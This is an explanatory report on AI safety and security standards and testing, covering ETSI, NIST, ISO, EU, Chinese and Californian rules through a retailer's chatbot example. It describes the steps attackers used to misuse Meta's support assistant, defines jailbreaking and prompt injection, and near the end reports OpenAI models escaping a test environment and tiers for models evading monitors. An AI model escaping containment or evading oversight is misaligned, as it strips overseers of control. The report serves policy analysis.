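# Continuous testing and evaluation of AI safety and digital security standards

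## What AI standards, safeguards and tests are

A standard is a written set of requirements for checking a product, service or organisation. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out what the firms that make and run AI systems have to do to keep those systems from causing harm and protect them against attack. They call for safeguards, which are protective measures, and for tests that show whether the safeguards work. Most of these practices are still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn them into legal requirements.

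Suppose a furniture retailer has a customer-service assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries and returns, looks up orders, changes addresses and issues refunds. As is common, the retailer pays an AI company for access to the language model that writes the replies instead of training its own.

### Models, systems and the firms behind them

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, here a customer's message into a reply. Most current models learned to do this from data. A system is one or more models together with the software, tools, data and settings through which people use them. The retailer's system includes the chat window, the connection to the order database, any filters on inputs and outputs, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model on its tone and rules. The same model can therefore behave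 well in one shop's assistant and badly in another's, and a test of the model alone leaves out most of what the retailer added.

ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator as any organisation that deploys one within its own infrastructure or maintains it there. In the example, the AI company is a developer and the retailer is an operator, but the retailer is also a developer if it assembles the assistant itself or adapts the model to its own trade. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" for roughly the same roles, and an operator that alters a system can become a provider. When something goes wrong, each company depends on the other for part of the repair, because the AI company does not know the shop's returns policy and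 the shop usually cannot retrain the model.

### Safety and digital security

Bengio and colleagues define safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or malicious misuse. Digital security means protecting a system, its data and its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from attack, theft and manipulation. Usage varies considerably. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by intent, treating unintentional failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems, but concedes that misuse is hard to place. Someone who uses the retailer's assistant to write fraudulent emails, for example, acts deliberately but has not broken into anything. Under Bengio and colleagues' wider definition, this is a safety problem.

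Air Canada's chatbot had a safety failure without a security failure, since nobody had attacked it. It told a customer named Moffatt that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight, but the airline's policy required passengers to apply beforehand. A Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for the wrong information, according to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal analysis of chatbots in customer service.

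The theft of customer data through the chat product Drift in August 2025 was a failure of security alone. Hackers stole access tokens, which let one program into another, from Salesloft, the company behind the AI chatbot that many firms run on their websites. They used the tokens to take large amounts of data from those firms' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. The reports don't link the theft to anything the chatbot told visitors. Like the retailer, the affected firms were operating another company's product.

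A 2026 incident at Meta was a security failure because outsiders broke into accounts, and also a safety failure because the AI system did the damage through its own actions. In March, the company had begun to roll out an AI support assistant that helped people back into locked Instagram and Facebook accounts. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) describes the method. An attacker opened a chat, gave the victim's username and asked to add a new email address that the attacker controlled. The assistant sent a verification code to that address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and the assistant offered a password reset. The attacker never had to prove ownership of the account. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders briefly defaced the Obama White House account with pro-Iranian messages. According to Meta's *Notice of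 security incident* (2026), the fault lasted from 17 April to 31 May. The Decoder reported that the company's filing with the attorney general of Maine listed at least 20,225 compromised accounts.

Accounts of the cause differ. The Indian Express treats the episode as a manipulation of the assistant through language. According to CyberInsider, Meta says the recovery tool worked as intended and the bug was in a separate code path. If Meta is right, the weakness was in the ordinary software around the model, and the fix belonged there.

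### Standards, laws, company frameworks and certificates

Courts and regulators can enforce a law against anyone it covers. A standard has force only when a law refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a firm decides to follow it. A firm that follows no AI standard can still be held liable under general law. In Air Canada's case, the tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*. General law also applies to the furniture retailer, whether or not it follows an AI standard.

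Large AI developers also write rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues use the term Frontier AI Safety Framework for a document in which a developer commits to specific safety or security measures once its systems reach predefined thresholds, such as an ability to help with biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The main difference from a standard is that the company chooses the thresholds and can revise them, whereas an outside body writes a standard. These frameworks also concern the most capable models and their gravest dangers, so they contain little about everyday matters such as a retailer's refunds.

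A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular system or organisation met a particular standard at the time of the assessment. The assessor's check is called a conformity assessment, and ETSI has a separate document on how to carry one out for its AI standard. The value of a certificate depends on the standard's requirements. If a standard requires a firm to maintain a process for managing risks, an assessor can certify that process without testing the firm's chatbot.

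### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm or attack. Some are built into the model, such as refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Others are placed around it. The retailer might filter incoming messages, give the assistant read-only access to most of the database, and require an employee's approval for refunds above a certain sum. If the approval rule is written in ordinary code, it applies whatever the model replies, whereas a system prompt telling the assistant not to grant large refunds works only when the model follows it. Code can also be wrong, as Meta's account of its own bug illustrates.

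Two kinds of attack are common in safeguard testing. Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get past a system's safeguards so that it produces harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon. Prompt injection means giving an AI system crafted instructions that override its operator's rules and make it do something its designers never intended.

To test a safeguard, a tester sends the system inputs that should trigger it and records the responses. A person, or often another AI model, then judges whether the safeguard worked in each case. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs look for ways to make the system fail. The tester may work for the developer, the operator or an outside body.

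### Why the same question gets different answers

All such testing has to account for the fact that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the reply should never vary.

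A model's answers to the same request can vary even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the text then diverges. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent one large model the same request, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". *Understanding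 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change a model's answers, most of all in models that reason at length before answering, where an early difference grows.

Engineers can remove this source of variation with software that keeps the order of additions fixed. Thinking Machines used such software and got 1,000 identical texts. In a separate speed test, an improved version took 42 seconds for a job that the usual software finished in 26. The output can still vary when the input does, and customers phrase the same complaint in different ways.

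When a model receives the same harmful request repeatedly, its decision to refuse or comply can change, not just its wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model across four temperatures, and had an AI judge label each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0 alone, with five runs, it changed for 5 to 12%, and some of those changes came from the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's. Changes were concentrated where the line between harmful and harmless is blurred, affecting 89% of copyright requests but none of the 15 about self-harm. For one of the models, a single run matched the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time.

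Those figures probably overstate the problem for a system that runs at temperature 0. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) studied harmful requests in encoded form. At temperature 0, only 12 to 58% of replies came back identical, but the verdict flipped in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases, and flips in one direction nearly cancelled flips in the other. An average over hundreds of requests is therefore fairly steady, but the verdict on any one request is much less so.

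The retailer's assistant also takes actions, and these can vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set simulated customer service, including refunds, booking changes and cancellations, and the other consisted of general research tasks. They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since both are predictable. Four successes in five give only 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Scores were low for every model, including the newest, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Smaller models were frequently as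 consistent as larger ones or more so, which suggests that greater capability alone will not fix the problem. The study used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so other assistants may do better or worse.

Suppose a certain trick gets an improper refund out of the assistant on one attempt in twenty. A single test of the trick has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the attempts are independent, 20 tests will all pass about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so a fraudster who tries the trick 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for testing AI agents in finance, therefore calls for repeated runs, with more runs where results vary or mistakes have worse consequences, and for minimum acceptable results that testers set before the first run.

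### From written requirement to harm

Whether a standard protects anyone depends on how four things connect: the written requirement, the firm's actual practice, the safeguard's measured performance, and the harm in the world. For the retailer, the requirement might be that the assistant confirm a customer's identity before changing an account. The practice is whether the retailer built this check and kept it through later updates. The performance is how often the check stops an impostor over many attempts, and the harm is the number of customers who lose their accounts or money.

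The chain from requirement to reduced harm can break at any link. The requirement may be too vague, or may call for a procedure that a firm can complete and still end up with a weak check. The firm may adopt the rule on paper and skip the work. The check may be in place and still fail one time in twenty. A check that does well in tests may do little to reduce harm, because attackers use a route that nobody tested. In March 2026 Meta wrote that its AI support system could prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes, according to a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Within weeks, intruders were using the support tool to take over accounts. If the bug was indeed in a separate code path, tests of the assistant's conversation alone could have found nothing wrong.

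The last link is also the hardest to examine. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results, the scores of AI systems on fixed sets of test tasks, cannot by themselves reliably predict risk in real use. They also found that systematic data on how often and how severely AI systems cause harm remain limited for most risks. The Instagram break-ins could be counted because owners notice when their accounts are stolen and state law required a filing. There is no such record when a customer believes a wrong answer about a refund and gives up.

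## What the standards require

What a firm has to show depends on how the requirement is worded. To meet a process requirement, the firm must carry out an activity, such as assessing risks, training staff or running a test. To meet a safeguard requirement, it must have a given protective measure in place, such as a limit on what an AI assistant can change in its order database. To meet a performance requirement, it must reach a measured result, such as letting no more than 1% of impostors past an identity check under stated test conditions.

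The furniture retailer could meet process and safeguard requirements and still leave its customers exposed. Suppose it assesses the risk of account theft and has the assistant send a verification code before changing a customer's details. If the code goes to an address that the person in the chat supplies, as happened at Meta, the retailer has met both requirements, but nearly every impostor gets through. If the standard also limited the share of impostors who succeed, the first proper test would reveal the fault.

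### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 covers digital security but not most questions of safety. It grew out of a voluntary British code of practice, which ETSI turned into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own and withdraw any conflicting standards, but firms do not have to follow it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes a companion guide that applies the requirements to cases such as a company's customer chatbot, a hospital's health advice chatbot and a fraud detection system.

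The standard groups 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles, which cover five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a firm can conform to the standard without following any of the recommendations. If a provision counts as binding when it contains at least one "shall", 49 of the 72 are binding and 23 are advisory. Only three of the eight provisions on maintenance are binding, compared with 46 of the 64 on the other four phases.

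Most of the binding provisions are about process, and a smaller number require safeguards. A sample, with the wording shortened:

| Provision | Content | Kind | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-5 | Create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery | Process | shall |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test models and systems that go to operators or users | Process | shall |
| 5.1.2-6 | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Safeguard | shall |
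| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes of model components | Safeguard | shall |
| 5.1.2-2 | Design and implement systems to withstand attacks | Performance, but with no measure | shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Process | should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Test again after a major update | Process | should |
| 5.4.2-2 | Analyse logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour | Process | should |
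| 5.4.2-4 | Monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes | Process | should |

Some of these requirements are easy to check. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and an assessor can see at once whether a developer has released one and whether it matches. Hall wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post for the British government department behind the original code, that the standard would contain "clear, testable requirements". That is a fair description of the requirements to release hashes and to publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities.

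Provision 5.1.2-2 has the most to do with whether a system is secure. Under it, developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. This is worded as a performance requirement, since it concerns a result, but it names no particular attack or level of resistance, and no AI system withstands every attack. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about an assistant and still disagree on whether it conforms. In practice, they would probably look for evidence that the firm had considered attacks and tested for them, so the provision would become a process requirement.

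The testing provisions do not set a pass mark either. Developers have to test what they release as part of a security assessment, and operators have to test before deployment with support from the developer. Both also have to re-run evaluations on released models they plan to use, so the retailer cannot simply rely on the AI company's published scores. If an attack on the refund function succeeds in 40% of the retailer's trials, the retailer has still done the required testing.

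Firms largely decide how to treat the risks they identify. Operators "shall" apply controls, but they may weigh the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". A developer that cannot resolve a threat must inform the operator, who must inform users. The retailer could still conform if it decided that a few improper refunds cost less than a stricter assistant. That may be sensible, because the retailer bears the loss. But customers bear much of the loss from account theft, so the retailer's tolerance is a poor guide to how much is acceptable.

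The provisions about change over time are uneven. A firm must do threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might exploit the system, whenever it adds or updates a setting. An operator must tell users before it updates a model, but retesting the system after a major update is only recommended. The retailer must log what the system and its users do but is only advised to check the logs for signs of trouble. If it doesn't check them, an attacker's first success would go unnoticed in the logs until someone had another reason to look.

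The standard recommends independent testers but does not require them, so a firm can test its own product alone, choosing the attacks, judging the replies and deciding when to stop. Developers have to support the operator's testing, but the standard only recommends that they share the findings of their own tests.

### The missing assessment specification

A conformity assessment specification could settle some of this by stating what evidence satisfies each provision. ETSI cites one, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's May 2026 article on the standard and its implementation guide does not mention TS 104 216, and neither do *ETSI Iunie 2026* (2026) and *ETSI iulie 2026* (2026), Romanian-language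 lists of ETSI's publications from June and July 2026. This suggests that firms were adopting the standard in mid-2026 without an agreed way to assess conformity to it.

Publishing TS 104 216 would be of limited help because the standard lists it as an informative reference. Firms can use it but do not have to follow it to conform, so any pass marks it contains would be optional.

Two other ETSI documents bear on this gap. ETSI (2026) announced a forthcoming report, TR 104 159, that applies the 13 principles to generative AI, with "more prescriptive specifications" where ETSI considers them necessary. The report is to cover subjects including deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. In January 2026 ETSI also launched TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuing conformity assessment. ETSI (2026) argued at the launch that a one-time audit is no longer enough for systems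 that change through updates, retraining and new data. The method may make checks more frequent, but assessors still need a criterion to check against, and provision 5.1.2-2 does not give them one.

### Frameworks from NIST and ISO

The most widely cited voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One expected outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated and documented its system's security and resilience. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so its content is almost entirely about process.

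NIST has since added documents on security, including a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025. The profile ranks the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as keeping an inventory of assets, by their importance to organisations that use AI, defend themselves with it, or face attackers who use it. It helps a firm decide what to do first but sets no pass-or-fail requirements.

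The planned security control overlays come closer to safeguard requirements. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to draw on, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including generative AI assistants and AI agents. The controls are specific enough that an assessor can look for each one. Many also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it reviews who has access, so a control's strictness can depend on the organisation.

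ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body can certify an organisation against it. An annex lists controls, and the organisation records which of them it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. Under one of these controls, the organisation defines how it verifies and validates its AI systems and sets its own criteria for doing so.

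A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is thus evidence that a firm manages its AI work in an orderly way. That is of some use to the retailer in choosing a supplier, because one with assigned responsibilities and regular audits is more likely to notice a fault and have someone to fix it. But the certificate does not cover how often prompt injection succeeds against the supplier's model.

### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standards

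Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The retailer's assistant would normally fall outside this category. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", perform consistently throughout their life, and resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including a process requirement to conduct and document adversarial testing.

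Article 15 has the same weakness as ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2, because the Act does not define "appropriate". Unusually, though, the article requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use. The provider still chooses the figure, but a buyer can point out when the system falls short of it.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the details the Act leaves out. If a provider follows such a standard and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard but was not written under that request, so following it does not create this presumption, even though ETSI says it supports the Act's cybersecurity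 provisions.

The standard that matters most here, prEN 18282, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists this cybersecurity specification for AI systems as open for public enquiry until 15 July 2026. The committee must then work through the comments before settling the final text. A companion standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* advertises it as a way to show regulators and customers that a system meets legal benchmarks, but a quality management standard is again mostly about process.

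The Act as adopted set deadlines of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The AI Omnibus, an amending package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Commission's main reason was that the standards were late. According to BSI, the British standards and certification body, the package would also stop assessors from reviewing or testing the training, validation and testing datasets of AI in regulated products, though they would still examine the maker's quality management system. Outside assessment of those products would then focus even more on the maker's processes.

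### China's pass marks

China has taken the opposite approach, at least for what a model writes. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical pass rates for generative AI services open to the public. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports the system through which providers register them with the authorities. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

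At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed types of risk. Under the method in an appendix, the tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types and updates it at least monthly. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software judges its answers to another 1,000. The model must reach 90% in both samples.

The appendix also covers refusals. The tester draws at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything. For training data, at least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items and at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software must be acceptable. A provider that misses any expected result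 in a category fails that category.

Some of the numbers measure effort instead of results. The appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting harmful content, updated weekly. The size of the library doesn't show what share of harmful messages it catches.

The Chinese text has firmer requirements for updates than ETSI's. Providers must set up a mechanism for reassessing safety after every important update, and the assessor checks that records of each reassessment exist.

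The standard has limits as a model for others. Its 31 types of risk begin with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and also include discrimination, copyright infringement and harm to health. A score of 90% therefore mixes political conformity with safety, and a foreign buyer would learn little about either from it. The 90% rule is in the body of the standard, while the refusal and training-data figures appear only in the appendix, which is for reference. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, says in a note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition and speed of the Chinese industry.

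Even this standard sets no pass mark for resistance to attack. Providers must continuously monitor inputs to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, and the assessor checks the documents, the detection measures and the logs. Like ETSI's standard, it doesn't show how often attacks get past an assistant's safeguards.

### Process requirements against performance requirements

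The standards mostly set process requirements, for good reasons. An instruction to model threats and test against them still makes sense when attackers change methods, whereas a requirement to block a specific jailbreak may be useless within months. Process requirements also suit many kinds of system. ETSI's guide has to cover both a hospital chatbot and a fraud detection system, and no single attack success rate would make sense for both. A small operator can carry out a risk assessment even if it can't afford a large test. Someone looking for the risks of a particular system may also find one that no committee foresaw.

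The objection is that a firm can do everything on the list and still have a poor safeguard. Process evidence is mostly documents, and a firm can write good documents about a bad system, especially if it decides when the work is done by its own tolerance for risk. Supporters can reply that the documents still matter. Test results on file can show a court or a customer that the firm knew of a weakness, though this helps mostly after the harm has occurred.

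The first argument for performance requirements is that a firm can fail them. They also let firms choose their method. A retailer that must keep improper refunds below a limit can use a better model, a filter or ordinary code. It can also compare two suppliers that take the same test, which it cannot do from their risk assessments.

However, a numerical threshold can lead firms to focus on their score. The Chinese standard, for example, suggests that providers make training safer by using a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model and then test it again. If those questions resemble the ones an assessor later draws, the score will rise faster than safety does. Using new questions reduces this problem but does not remove it. Once the threshold is 90%, a provider that scores 91% also has little reason to improve, and 90% may be far too low for medical advice and needlessly high for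 a toy.

On balance, these objections weigh against a single performance threshold for every AI system, but much less against thresholds for a particular system and danger. A general standard can reasonably be limited to process requirements and a few well-chosen safeguards, provided that the required processes include setting a pass mark before testing and recording the result against it. ETSI's standard does not require this step, though the committee could have required it without choosing a number itself.

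### One provision rewritten

Provision 5.1.2-2 shows how much a firm has to decide before "withstand" becomes something a tester can check. For the retailer's assistant, a testable version could read:

> Version 4.2 of the assistant shall resist attempts by customers to obtain refunds that the returns policy does not allow. Version 4.2 consists of the model, system prompt, filters and tool permissions in its release record. The tester shall simulate attackers who each have a customer account, no inside knowledge and up to 20 chats of 30 messages. Before release, the operator shall show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such attackers would receive any such refund. The operator shall repeat the test, with newly published attack methods added, before any listed component changes and at least every three months.

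Naming the version ties the result to the system the tester examined. Without it, the retailer could test in spring, rewrite the system prompt in summer and still show customers the spring result. The threat is deliberately narrow. It leaves out the theft of access tokens, as in the Drift case, and the unexpected inputs and system failures that the original provision also covers. Each of these would need its own requirement. The resulting long list is a drawback of testable requirements, and it partly explains the appeal of a word like "withstand".

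The attacker's budget changes the result more than any other element. A trick that seldom works in one chat will often work at least once in 20, so the rewritten requirement counts attackers instead of chats. If the chats are independent, limiting success to 5% of attackers with 20 chats each allows a success rate of about 0.26% per chat, or one in 390. An attacker with 2,000 chats would probably still succeed, but the test would not have covered that case. Enforcing a limit on chats per account in code would make the assumed budget more realistic.

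An attack counts as successful only if the payment system issues an improper refund, whatever the assistant wrote. If the model agrees to the refund but the approval rule stops the payment, the attack has failed. This measure works for theft but misses false promises. Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot told a customer, so false statements about refunds need a separate measure.

The 95% confidence level determines how much testing is enough. If exactly 5% of attackers could defeat a system, 59 simulated attackers would all fail about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). The smallest test that meets the requirement is therefore one in which 59 simulated attackers all fail, and a test with only ten would not be enough. The calculation assumes that the simulated attackers are a fair sample of the attackers in question, which depends on how the tester measures the safeguard.

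The retailer has to derive the 5% threshold from the loss it is willing to bear, because the arithmetic doesn't justify it. If the code requires an employee's approval for any refund above €50, each successful attack costs little, and 5% may be lenient but affordable. If the assistant could change bank details, 5% would be indefensible, and a much lower threshold would need a much larger test. An operator who sets the threshold before testing also has to defend it in writing, which is harder than declaring afterwards that the results were acceptable.

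The retest condition depends on the AI company, because it controls the model, which is one of the listed components. If the company replaces the model without notice, the retailer will not know to retest and will be operating a system that nobody has checked. ETSI's provision 5.4.1-3 recommends, but again does not require, that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through early access or fixed versions that operators can keep using. The retailer would have to secure that help in its contract with the AI company, along with enough notice to test 59 attackers before a change goes live.

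## What makes a standard transparent

The retailer's rewritten refund requirement would do customers little good if nobody outside the company could read it or find out whether the assistant met it. People may call a standard transparent because anyone can read its requirements, anyone can read its test methods, firms publish their results, or outsiders can verify those results. A firm can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

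### Requirements, methods, results and verification

Publishing the requirements is the easiest part of making a standard transparent. ETSI lets anyone download EN 304 223 for free, but ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001, so a customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a supplier's website has to pay to learn what it covers. Even when requirements are free to read, customers also need test results. If the retailer published its 5% limit on improper refunds without any results, customers could not tell whether it was meeting that limit.

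China's GB/T 45654 has public requirements and partly public methods. Anyone can read its sample sizes and pass marks, but each tester builds its own bank of questions. Two chatbots can both score 92% on questions of very different difficulty, and a reader of the standard can't tell which test was harder.

A published result can be hard to interpret without a description of the test. Suppose an AI company tells a retailer that its model resists 98% of prompt injection attacks. If the figure counts single attempts, about a third of attackers with 20 tries each will get through. If it counts attackers who each had 20 tries, only 2% of them will. The retailer would want much tighter limits on the refunds the model can issue in the first case than in the second.

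To verify the 98% figure, an outsider needs the attacks or a way to produce similar ones, the scoring rule, and access to the version that the company tested. If the company has since withdrawn that version, nobody else can repeat the test. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could repeat the test and confirm the figure without making the attacks or replies public, but customers would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company.

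### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their large general-purpose models. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

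Some of that fall comes from the scoring. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several became stricter. Four of the 13 companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, had also not been scored before. The 18-point drop is therefore weak evidence that firms became that much more secretive in a year, though an average of 40 under the new criteria is still low.

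Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but they disclose less about their methods, third-party involvement, reproducibility, and train-test overlap (how much of the test material was also in the training data). This makes the results harder to check. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company that reported poor safeguards could outscore a careful one that disclosed little.

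The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the 2025 rankings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests this is because large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, fear of embarrassment will raise disclosure only to about the industry average, and anything more will probably require a law.

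### California's SB 53

California has such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The furniture retailer is far outside this group, but its AI supplier may well be in it.

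It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harms such as stolen Instagram accounts or wrong advice about air fares fall far below this threshold.

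A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of third parties, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards, but it requires the company to follow the rules it writes for itself.

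A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must include summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use outside evaluators. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

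Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and mainly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

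The best-known AI incident of 2026 may not count as a critical safety incident under California law. In July, OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it qualifies only if the law's deception clause applies. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models for this kind of conduct during training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

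A large developer that violates its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so customers, competitors and watchdog groups can complain publicly about a breach but can't take the developer to court under this law.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

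OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The newer framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

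The risk tiers run from 1 to 3. For loss of control, a tier 1 model works below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads its written reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control.

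On 14 September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported the allegation for Fortune in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards that accompanied these releases assigned a tier in any category.

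OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It pointed to its system cards, which rated the models under the Preparedness Framework and gave Astra's cyber abilities a "critical" rating, the framework's highest. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

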